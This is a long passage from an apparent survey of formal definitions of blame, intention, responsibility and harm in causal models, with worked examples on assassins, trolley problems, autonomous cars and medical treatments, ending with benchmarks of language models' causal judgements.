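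A separate sample of 320 cases had no planted causes. In 5.6% of the cases where faults had caused a loss, repairing the faults one at a time showed no effect. In 27.8%, the separate effects of the repairs did not add up to the total. These rates depend on how the simulation generates faults, and the agents were fixed procedures, not language models. If an agent could decide differently on each run, exact replay would be impossible, and the program would have to estimate from many runs whether a second fault had hidden the effect of the first.

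## What the agent believed, intended and could have avoided

Rerunning a case can show whether a decision changed the outcome. Before blaming whoever made the decision, we also need to know what they expected, what they were trying to achieve and whether they had a reasonable alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness and intention separately from causation. They do not merge the three into a single score, because they see no clear way to weigh intention against blameworthiness.

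### How far an act raised the risk

Their degree of blameworthiness compares an act with one alternative at a time:

Degree of blameworthiness = (P₁ − P₂) × (N − extra cost) / N

P₁ is the probability of the outcome given the act, and P₂ is its probability given the alternative, both judged before the agent acts. The extra cost is how much more effort, danger or distress the alternative would have involved. As in Friedenberg and Halpern's version for groups, a larger N gives cost less weight, and the final score is the highest score that any alternative produces.

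The cost factor is meant for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. The difference in probability is 1, but if N is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, Bob's score is close to 0.

In another case, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth person's risk of death falls from 1 to 0.2. The agent does nothing. For the sixth person's death, the difference in risk is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If pulling the lever is effortless, the agent's blameworthiness for that death is 0.8. If pulling it has a cost of 1 and N is 10, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8 × 9/10 = 0.72. For the other five deaths, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent is not blameworthy for them.

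A better option was available, but it was better only for the sixth person. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding which outcomes to charge someone with. The agent's score therefore depends on how the charge is worded, and is 0.8 for "all six died" but 0 for "at least five died".

*Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame* (Hammond and Belle, 2021) gives an example with less at stake. Alfred is walking to work and thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. If he goes back for his umbrella, there is a 50% chance that he will be late. Being on time is worth 2 to him and staying dry is worth 3. If he goes back and is late, how blameworthy is he?

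He would not have been late if he had kept walking, so going back raised the probability of his being late by 0.5. Going back has an expected value of 3 + 1 = 4, and walking on has one of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, which is 0.5 lower. With N = 2, his blameworthiness is 0.5 × (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.375.

This calculation includes every consequence in the cost, even the lateness itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose which consequences to count. If the modeller counted only getting wet, the extra cost of walking on would be 1.5 and Alfred's score would fall to 0.125. Two people who agree on all of Alfred's probabilities and preferences can therefore disagree by a factor of three about how much to blame him.

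The probabilities need not be the agent's own, as with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. If a drunk driver thinks an accident is unlikely and then runs over a pedestrian, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use his estimate. They concede, however, that people will disagree about what a reasonable person would have believed.

The formula works badly for good outcomes. Bob scores 1 for Tom's survival if he leaves Tom alone, because he could have shot him. For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an act only with a default, such as doing nothing. They raise the score for acts that demand more of the agent and give no praise for results that the agent did not intend.

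### Working out what an agent intended

In the ordinary trolley problem, pulling the lever raises the probability that the man on the side track dies from 0 to 1. Most people still think that pulling it is reasonable, partly because the agent intends to save five people, not to kill one. HERA reads the agent's intentions from a list, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive them from the agent's probabilities and utilities, assuming that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

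The idea is that someone who acts in order to achieve a result would have no reason to act if the result were guaranteed. An agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing *a* if, for some alternative *b*:

Expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b* with O held at the value *a* would give it

If each death in the trolley problem has a utility of −1, pulling the lever is worth −1 and leaving it is worth −5. To test whether the agent intended to save the five, we hold their survival fixed and leave the lever alone. Nobody dies, which is worth 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to pull. This means the agent intended to save them. To test whether the agent intended the man's death, we hold his death fixed and leave the lever alone. Now six people die, which is worth −6, so the agent would still rather pull, and the man's death counts as a side effect.

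In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible here. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use three variables, for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops in time. If we hold the hit fixed and the agent does not pull the lever, the man dies and the trolley stops. This outcome is worth −1, the same as pulling the lever, so the agent intended to hit him. If we hold only his death fixed, the trolley still kills the five, so the agent did not intend him to die.

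The answer changes in a coarser model without the variable for the hit, where the man's death stops the trolley and the agent did intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the coarser model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is a reasonable way to choose between the models, but it requires knowing how the agent pictured the situation, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the definition.

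Testing one outcome at a time fails when an agent wants two things. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are sitting, and he wants both dead. If Rufus's death were guaranteed, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so neither death would count as intended. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would leave the agent with no reason to act if all of them were guaranteed. For Louis, this set contains both deaths.

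Under a further condition, an agent intends a result only if it is the best of those the agent thought possible. This separates the result the agent hoped for from what it was trying to influence. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

Intentions also depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative was another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents, he intended only to impress her.

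By this test, the speaker factory's automated agent did not intend the harm. It wants the speakers, so it would still start production if the village were certain to lose its water anyway. Whether it is responsible for the harm depends on its other options and what it believed about them.

### Three ways to fill in one scheme

Beckers arranges the competing definitions of responsibility in a common scheme. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

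- Control: the agent had control over its action.
- Causation: the action caused the outcome.
- Knowledge, or the epistemic condition: the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently.

Philosophers debate what control requires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as a capacity for intentional agency, for choice between alternatives and for causal control over the resulting actions. On that account, moral responsibility requires free will and also a capacity for moral thought. Beckers sets this debate aside and takes an AI system to control any action that results from the correct operation of its program. By this standard, both factories' agents had control.

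People may not separate the conditions so neatly. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those with one.

The knowledge condition is circular as it stands because it uses "responsible" to define responsibility. Each definition removes the circularity by specifying what the agent should have tried to avoid.

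| Definition | The action must be a cause according to | The agent must have believed that some alternative had |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | The NESS test, direct causes only | A lower chance of causing the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | The modified Halpern-Pearl definition | A lower chance of the outcome |
| Beckers | CNESS | A lower chance of the outcome, or the same chance of the outcome and a lower chance of causing it |

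The middle row is Beckers's reconstruction, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not define responsibility outright.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) work with games, in which several people each choose a strategy and the choices together determine the outcome. Their central idea is the avoidance potential of a strategy, which is the number of feasible combinations of the other people's choices in which the agent would not be a cause of the outcome. The outcome may still happen in those cases. An agent is responsible if it was a cause and had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential. Beckers replaces the count with a probability.

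Braham and van Hees's condition that an alternative be "reasonable" plays the same role as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cost factor, but it is either met or not, whereas the cost factor reduces blame by degrees. A driver who hands over his car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery the thief uses it for, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life. Braham and van Hees leave it to a separate moral theory to specify which alternatives are reasonable, and that can determine whether the agent is responsible.

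They show this with an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker votes no on a different question, so each question passes by two votes to one and the pay cut goes ahead, although all three oppose it. Pettit concludes that the group is responsible but no member is. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have avoided being a cause of the pay cut by voting no on all three questions. Whether all three are responsible or Pettit is right then depends on whether it is reasonable to expect people to vote against their own beliefs.

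Beckers mainly objects that the games in this approach have no intermediate steps. They cannot distinguish an assassin whose bullet kills from one whose bullet comes too late, because a list of strategies leaves out what the bullets did. Braham and van Hees acknowledge a related problem. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim, and another had planned to shoot only if the victim had not been poisoned. The plan guarantees the victim's death, so the NESS test counts the second assassin as a cause even though he never fired. Beckers avoids both problems by using causal models, which can include the bullets and the decision not to shoot.

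### Two assassins who fire together

The definitions disagree most sharply about a case that Braham and van Hees call Two Snipers. Two assassins fire at the same moment, and both bullets pierce the victim's heart. Either would have been enough:

Dies := Shoots1 or Shoots2

Each assassin was certain that the other would fire. Both shots are causes under all three definitions of causation, if part of a cause counts as a cause, so the verdict depends on the knowledge condition.

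The first assassin is certain that the second will fire, so he puts the victim's chance of dying at 1 whether or not he fires himself. The difference between the two chances is 0, which makes his blameworthiness 0 whatever the adjustment for cost. The same calculation gives 0 for the second assassin, so by this measure neither is blameworthy for the death, even though both deliberately shot the victim dead.

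The blameworthiness formula fails here in the same way as the but-for test. It averages over every situation the first assassin thought possible, but he thought only one was possible, and in it his shot made no difference. More generally, if an act can promote an outcome but never prevent it, P₁ − P₂ is the probability that the act would be a but-for cause.

The first assassin is certain to be a cause of the death if he fires and has no chance of being one if he does not. Braham and van Hees hold him responsible because he could have reduced this probability from 1 to 0 and chose not to. They hold the second assassin responsible for the same reason. Beckers agrees, because holding fire would have lowered the chance of causing the death without changing the chance that the victim died.

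*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody is responsible because no single agent could have prevented the outcome, and illustrates it with two polluting factories. Beckers finds it unacceptable to conclude that nobody is responsible in the case of the assassins, or in that of a ten-member firing squad whose members are all sure that the others will shoot.

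Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a blameworthiness score of 0 in a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith's drink. If he had not, a man named Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones's poisoning caused the death and he intended it, but his score is 0 if he was certain that Black would succeed. They defend this by comparing it to an election in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army will install anyway. If the army is certain to succeed, they find it reasonable that Jones is not blameworthy for the result. They add that nobody can reasonably be certain of such a thing, so in practice the score will be above 0.

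This reply helps only with the yes-or-no question. If each assassin is 99% sure that the other will fire, the difference is 0.01, and by the middle row of the table that is enough to make both responsible. But 0.01 is also their degree of blameworthiness, which seems far too low for a murderer. The election is also an easier case than the shooting. Voting for a candidate is innocent in itself, so we can easily excuse Jones the voter, but Jones the poisoner set out to kill someone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could say that his intention makes up for the missing blameworthiness, but they give no rule for combining the two.

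The same calculation applies to the speaker factory's automated agent. If it assigns an 80% probability to the medicine factory discharging untreated waste at the same time, its own discharge raises the risk to the village from 0.8 to 1. Leaving cost aside, its degree of blameworthiness is 0.2, compared with a degree of blame of 0.6 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. If the agent is certain that the medicine factory will discharge, the degree of blameworthiness is 0 and the degree of blame is 0.5.

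Suppose instead that both factories' agents follow Beckers's condition and avoid becoming responsible for harm. Each is certain that the other will discharge, so it expects the village to lose its water whatever it does, but it can still avoid being a cause by keeping its own factory shut. Both factories therefore stay shut and the village keeps its water, whereas two agents that ran HERA's Kantian principle with the same beliefs would both start production. If only one agent follows the condition, however, its factory makes no speakers and the village loses its water anyway. Beckers's definition also ignores the patients who need the other factory's medicines, because he leaves the drawbacks of alternatives to a later definition of blame.

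Making responsibility depend on the chance of being a cause also has an awkward consequence, as one of Braham and van Hees's own examples shows. Joan would like to attend a wedding with two friends. One is going to a concert instead, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend. Braham and van Hees say that she is not responsible for the three friends' failure to attend together, since she could not have made all three attend. Yet her absence was sufficient for that failure, and she would have avoided being a cause of it by going to the wedding alone. Under their formula she therefore seems to be responsible, for the same reason as the assassins.

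Beckers's definition leads to the same verdict on Joan, but he regards responsibility as weaker than blame, so someone can be responsible for an outcome without deserving any criticism for it. On this view, Joan is responsible for something harmless and the assassins are responsible for a death. This is a fair reply, but most of the difference between Joan and the assassins then depends on a definition of blame that he has not yet given.

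### Why the chance of the outcome comes first

If lowering the chance of being a cause is what matters in the assassins' case, why not use it everywhere, as Braham and van Hees do? Beckers answers with a bomb that has three detonators and two switches:

Detonator1 := Switch1 and not Switch2

Detonator2 := Switch2 and not Switch1

Detonator3 := Switch1

Any one detonator is enough to set off the bomb. The first assassin controls Switch1 and the second controls Switch2. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on Switch1. He turns on Switch2, which guarantees an explosion. Switch1 stays off, and the second detonator sets off the bomb.

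| The second assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that this choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch2 on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Switch2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If he turns Switch2 on, his choice is a cause of the explosion only if Switch1 is off, because when Switch1 is on the third detonator works whatever he does. If he leaves Switch2 off, the bomb explodes only if Switch1 is on. Two detonators then work, one of them partly because Switch2 is off, so leaving it off counts as a cause of the explosion.

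The second assassin therefore minimised his chance of causing the explosion by turning on Switch2, so he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. But he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, and the bomb would not have gone off without his act. Beckers concludes that an agent's first duty is to minimise the chance of the outcome, and that the chance of causing it matters only when choosing between options that leave the outcome equally likely.

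The ranking is sensible, since most potential victims would care more about whether the bomb goes off than about who sets it off. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on counting an untouched switch as a cause of an explosion that would have happened anyway. The switch is a cause under both CNESS and the Halpern-Pearl definition, but in Sarmiento and colleagues' action language, leaving a switch alone is not an event and so cannot be a cause. The second assassin's chance of causing the explosion by doing nothing would then be 0, and he would be responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition as well.

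### Turning the two conditions into a degree

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is different from Chockler and Halpern's measure of the same name. Anyone who is not responsible has a degree of 0. For anyone else, we first find the best alternative: among the actions that make the outcome least likely, take the one least likely to cause it. The degree is then:

(rise in the chance of the outcome) + α × (rise in the chance of causing it)

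Both rises are measured against the best alternative to the agent's action, and a fall in the chance of causing the outcome counts as 0. The number α is the weight of the second rise relative to the first.

The assassin with the bomb has a degree of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, because his chance of causing the explosion fell. Each of the two assassins who were certain of each other has a degree of 0 + α × 1 = α. Beckers does not fix a value for α, so the modeller chooses the degree in the case that his definition was designed to handle.

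The measure is more informative when the agents have different beliefs. Suppose one assassin almost always shoots and the other almost never does, but this time both fire and either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. The reliable assassin thought there was a 10% chance that the other would fire, so his degree is 0.9 + α. The hesitant one thought there was a 90% chance that the other would fire, so his degree is 0.1 + α. The reliable assassin is more responsible because he had more reason to think that the victim's life depended on him.

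If both bullets were needed to kill, the order reverses. The reliable assassin expected only a 10% chance that his shot would achieve anything, so he gets 0.1 + 0.1α, while the hesitant one gets 0.9 + 0.9α. Beckers notes that this matches experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado. People assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically when either of two actions was enough for an outcome, and to the agent who acted unusually when both were needed. Kirfel and Lagnado had trouble explaining the first result, but Beckers's measure predicts both.

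### Learning the numbers from data

All these definitions need probabilities, and most also need utilities or some other way to compare costs. The examples so far use made-up numbers. *Knowledge representation and acquisition for ethical AI* argues that formal accounts of causes and intentions must also address how a machine can acquire such knowledge and reason with it quickly enough. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) presents a system that learns the numbers from records of past decisions and then computes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness.

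Each record lists the circumstances, what someone decided and, where available, what happened. The system fits a probability distribution to the records and represents it as a branching diagram that a computer can query quickly. The user can add rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as a positive scan result for a patient who was never scanned. The calculation time grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the system can skip every combination the rules exclude.

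If the user does not supply utilities, the system infers them from people's choices. It assumes that the probability of a decision is proportional to its expected utility, so an option people choose twice as often as another has twice the expected utility. It also assumes that the recorded circumstances include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Otherwise, the system could treat a correlation as an effect.

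Hammond and Belle tested the system on three datasets. The fit in the table is the log likelihood on records they kept back for testing, and values closer to 0 are better.

| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no variables | Combinations the rules allow | Fit with rules | Fit without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 100,000 | 12 | 52 of 4,096 | −2.063 | −2.564 |
| Teamwork game | 7,446 | 21 | 4,800 of 2,097,152 | −5.457 | −5.556 |
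| Trolley survey | 360 | 23 | 180 of 8,388,608 | −4.785 | −6.529 |

The rules helped most in the trolley survey, which had the fewest records.

In the simulated lung cancer records, doctors usually followed a recommended strategy for choosing between a CT scan and a riskier surgical examination of the chest. The system learned to make the recommended choice most of the time at every stage. When a patient died during diagnosis, it gave a score of 0 for omitting the surgical examination, which is right because the examination could only have raised the risk of death. When a false positive could lead to the wrong treatment, relying on the less accurate CT scan scored 0.013 and relying on the surgical examination scored 0.

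The teamwork records came from more than 1,000 people who played a game about assigning tasks to virtual workers. Players reported their strategies and how happy they were with the result, and Hammond and Belle measured utility by happiness. They tested their assumption that people more often choose what is better for them, and found no clear relationship between how often players used a strategy and how happy it made them. They suggest that players may have misreported their strategies or had too little practice to learn which ones worked, and they keep the assumption because it is so plausible. But the cost factor depends on these utilities, so if people's choices are a poor guide to what they value, the system will excuse the wrong acts.

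For the trolley survey, Hammond and Belle asked people what they would do in 30 scenarios. The characters on the two tracks included a stranger, a crowd of 100, a best friend and the participant's family. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch that worked 60% of the time, push whoever was on the side track into the train's path, which worked 80% of the time, or jump in front of the train themselves. In all 30 scenarios, the choice the system rated most likely was the one most participants had made.

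The blame scores for these scenarios behave much as one would hope:

- If five people are on the main track, someone who flips the switch scores 0 for their deaths compared with someone who does nothing. Compared with every option, the score is 0.307, because jumping in front of the train would have saved them for certain.
- If there is a 30% chance that the people on the side track are the agent's family, flipping the switch scores 0.264 for the family's deaths. At 60%, it scores 0.554.
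- If the agent does nothing and the crowd of 100 dies, the score falls from 0.153 to 0.110 as the chance that the family is on the side track rises from 30% to 60%, because saving the crowd would have cost the agent more.

These results show that the system applies the formula correctly and that its scores move in the directions its designers expected, but not that people would agree with the scores. Hammond and Belle compared the system's predicted choices with human choices, but they did not ask anyone how much blame the agents deserved, and they say that a proper measure of correctness might require an extensive survey. They also recognise that their check on the learned utilities in the trolley survey is partly circular, because it compares the value the system gave each character's life with how often that character survived, and both figures come from the same answers.

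More data would not help the system judge the case of the two assassins. If it learned from a long record of killings that the second assassin always fires, it would assign a higher probability to the victim dying anyway, and its score for the first assassin would approach 0.

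## Defining harm with causal models

Measures of blame start from an outcome already labelled as bad, but causing a bad outcome does not always harm someone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give the example of an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. Its safety standard gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it would hit the other car in eight seconds. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, he and the other driver would have suffered much worse injuries.

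The car caused Bob's injury, since he would not have hit the fence if it had not steered there. But he would have been worse off if it had carried on. Whether the car harmed him depends on whether we compare his injury with the worse crash or with an ordinary journey home.

### Counterfactual harm

The most widely accepted definition among philosophers is that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. The modeller chooses a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment, and assigns utilities that represent the person's preferences. The harm is then an average over everything that might have happened under the default:

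Harm = sum over possible outcomes of the default of (probability of that outcome, given what actually happened) × (utility lost)

The utility lost is how much better off the person would have been under the default, or 0 if they would have been no better off. Benefit is defined the same way, with gains in place of losses.

A hypothetical disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the first. If the default is no treatment and survival is worth 1, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without treatment.

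Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default. A program that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To give harm more weight than benefit, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the program's harm aversion.

Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In one of their examples, an AI assistant manages a volatile $80 investment. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. A program that penalises variance never chooses the trade, and may cancel the investment to avoid market swings that it did not cause. A sufficiently harm-averse program makes the trade, because it cannot leave the investor worse off.

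### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues applied their measure to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a statistical model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much each daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, and they measured harm against a dose of zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no harm aversion and 17.3 mg with harm aversion, λ, set to 100. Near the best dose, giving up 0.2% of the drug's effect halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

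These figures depend on the assumption that the random factors in a patient's response are the same at every dose. The trials could not check this, because nobody can observe how a patient on one dose would have responded to another at the same time.

### The stolen golf clubs

The basic formula has the same trouble with preemption as the but-for test. Suppose Alice steals a golfer's clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not:

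EveSteals := not AliceSteals

HasClubs := not (AliceSteals or EveSteals)

If the default is that Alice does not steal, the golfer loses the clubs either way, so the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues therefore add a path-specific version, which counts only the effects along chosen causal paths. They block the path from Alice's choice to Eve's, so that Eve still steals nothing, as in the actual case. The golfer would then keep the clubs if Alice left them alone. The clubs are worth 1, so Alice causes a harm of 1.

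This does not help with the simultaneous version of the factories story. The speaker factory's discharge did not affect the medicine factory's, so there is no path between them to block. Neither factory harmed the village compared with staying shut, under either version of the formula. A modeller could avoid this result by treating the two discharges as a single action.

### Causing an outcome below the default

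Beckers and colleagues use the Halpern-Pearl definition to decide what an act caused. Instead of a default action they use a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. The act, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

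It *strictly* harms them if, in addition, the alternative would have led to an outcome at least as good as the actual one. The second condition lets us hold other variables at their actual values, whereas the extra condition lets them all adjust to the alternative.

In the car example, let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. Suppose the manufacturer has programmed the car to either steer into the fence or do nothing. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car, and imagine that it did not steer into the fence, Bob is unhurt. Steering therefore caused a mild injury instead of none, and if the default utility is 1, the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have led to the worse crash. The manufacturer can therefore concede the harm and argue that it was justified.

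Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into oncoming traffic and back again without injury. If we add this third option to the model, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The dispute is then about what Bob could have done in eight seconds, which a court can at least investigate.

Beckers and colleagues also describe a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. The drone cannot distinguish between two camps that are close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It considers only the refugees' expected utility and drops the bomb, but hits the refugees.

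The refugees would have died anyway, so there is no harm under the basic counterfactual formula if the default is holding fire. Under the causal definition, we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them and suppose that the drone did not bomb them, in which case they survive. If the default is staying alive, the drone harmed them. It also strictly harmed them, since holding fire would have led to an outcome no worse than the actual one. Harming them does not make the drone blameworthy. If bombing gave the refugees their only chance of survival, it lowered their risk of death compared with holding fire.

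### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, went on to define the amount of harm:

Harm = the lower of (default utility, utility of the better outcome) − actual utility

If the result is negative or the act did not cause the outcome, the harm is 0. If several alternatives would give different amounts, the harm is the largest of them. Bob's harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

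The formula limits harm by what the person could expect and by what was possible. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and Alice has only $5 in cash. If each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, a $1 tip harms him by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and a $5 tip does not harm him. If Alice has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, although a $30 tip would maximise his utility.

For the two medical treatments, Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each option with all the others. The second treatment harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease. The first also has a death rate of 20%, but it harms 16% of patients, because four fifths of those who die would have survived on the second treatment. Richens and colleagues calculate 10% for the second treatment and 0% for the first.

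Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so would be preferable to one that uses the second treatment. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone. But the program that Richens and colleagues propose also takes utility into account, and would choose the second treatment over none unless λ were above 3. They reply that the first treatment did not harm the 16% but was only less effective for them than the second would have been, and that medicine usually measures harm against a placebo or no treatment.

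Adding up harm across a population raises further problems. A hospital that maximised total utility would kill a healthy passer-by if his organs could save five patients. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by taking everyone's current health as the default, so that only the passer-by can suffer harm. They also let a modeller adjust how heavily small probabilities count, and add a penalty when a policy's harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group.

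### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies both approaches to three of these problems. The default actions are not stealing, keeping one's own clubs and not steering. The default utilities are those of having the clubs, not having them and being unhurt.

| Case | Counterfactual harm | Path-specific harm | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steals the clubs before Eve can | No | Yes | Strict harm |
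| Alice decides not to give her own clubs away | No | No | No harm |
| The car hits the fence to avoid a worse crash | No | Yes | Harm, but not strict harm |

Richens and colleagues argue that cases in which someone causes a loss to prevent a worse one require both of their measures. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues want to say that only the thief harmed Bob. They therefore use the path-specific measure for the theft and the basic one for the shooting, on the grounds that Alice shot Bob precisely because doing so would change what Eve did. A program would therefore need to know Alice's motive before it could choose a measure. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing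 paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Their own definition classifies both cases as harm but not strict harm, and leaves the moral difference to a later judgement.

The causal definition has more trouble with failing to benefit someone. Suppose Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know this, decides not to give him her clubs, and Eve robs him. For Eve to have harmed Bob, his default utility must be higher than his utility from being robbed. But Alice's gift would have prevented the robbery, so by the same default she harmed him too. Richens and colleagues can avoid this by making it Alice's default to keep her clubs, because they set a default for the person acting. The causal definition sets a default utility for the person affected, so the same value applies to both Eve and Alice.

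Another of their counterexamples involves an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier because there is no rescue attempt, but a second sniper would have shot him if there had been one. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so under the causal definition the officer harmed him. This seems wrong, because nothing the officer could have done would have kept the soldier alive. The result comes from the same method of holding facts fixed that gave the right answer about the refugees.

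### Who chooses the default

Both groups leave the choice of default to the modeller. Richens and colleagues treat it as part of the question, like the choice of comparison group in a drug trial. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it, and consider it an advantage that people can express disagreements about harm as different choices of default. Keeping one's golf clubs is normally harmless, but not if the owner is a shop clerk whose customer has already paid, or a professional golfer who has given his caddy a set every season. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one.

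The default can also determine which medical treatment a program recommends. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable but not fully healthy, while surgery offers a cure with a small risk of death. If the default is full health, surgery has the lower expected harm. If the default is instead the patient's present condition, because they have grown used to the medication, medication has no expected harm and surgery has some.

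The car's manufacturer could use this freedom to avoid a finding that Bob was harmed. If it set the default utility at 0.5, on the grounds that nobody can expect to escape such an emergency unhurt, the first condition would fail and there would be no harm. It could get the same result from the counterfactual formula by making steering into the fence the default action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes using the causal definition in safety specifications, with the default utility supplied as part of the model, so whoever writes the specification would decide in advance which injuries count as harm.

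### Objections from medical statistics

Even with an agreed default, counterfactual harm is hard to measure. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out that a randomised trial generally cannot show how many individuals a treatment harmed. If 20% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups, the treatment may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have killed 20% and saved another 20%. They describe an alternative called interventionist harm, which occurs when patients with the same relevant features would do worse on average with the treatment than without it. Trials can measure interventionist harm, but neither of the treatments that Richens and colleagues compare is harmful by this standard, since both raise the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

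Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments in pairs can also produce a circle. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one sixth die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs.
- With weak antibiotics, one sixth recover without side effects and the rest develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs.

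Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so ranking the options by how many patients each helps or harms leads in a circle. Comparing expected utilities avoids this. If the six possible outcomes score from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, all three options average 3.5 and rank equally.

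The circle arises because this method counts how many patients do worse, regardless of how much worse, and changes the baseline between comparisons. Richens and colleagues weigh the size of each loss. If a program uses their formula to compare all three options with the same default, each option gets a single score, so there can be no circle, although a different default could change the order.

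## How well language models judge causes in written cases

All the definitions so far need a model written by hand. A large language model can instead take a story as ordinary text and answer a question about it, such as whether a gardener named Benni caused some plants to dry out. Researchers then score the response against an answer key, and what the score means depends on where the key came from.

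*AC-REASON* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of Benni, a gardener. His employer tells him and another gardener, Alex, to use only one fertiliser, because mixing chemicals can damage plants. Alex puts it in a blue can but tells Benni that it is in the green one, which holds a different fertiliser. Benni uses the green can, and the plants that receive both fertilisers dry out. Those plants would not have received both without his act, so it passes the but-for test and therefore also meets the Halpern-Pearl definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered, for this reason, that Benni was a cause. This was marked wrong because the answer key is meant to match what most people would say, and its answer is no.

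### How norms affect people's answers

People's causal judgements depend partly on norms. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a merry-go-round horse that can support only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, also climbs on, and the horse breaks. Both children are but-for causes, but people tend to pick out Billy, who broke the rule.

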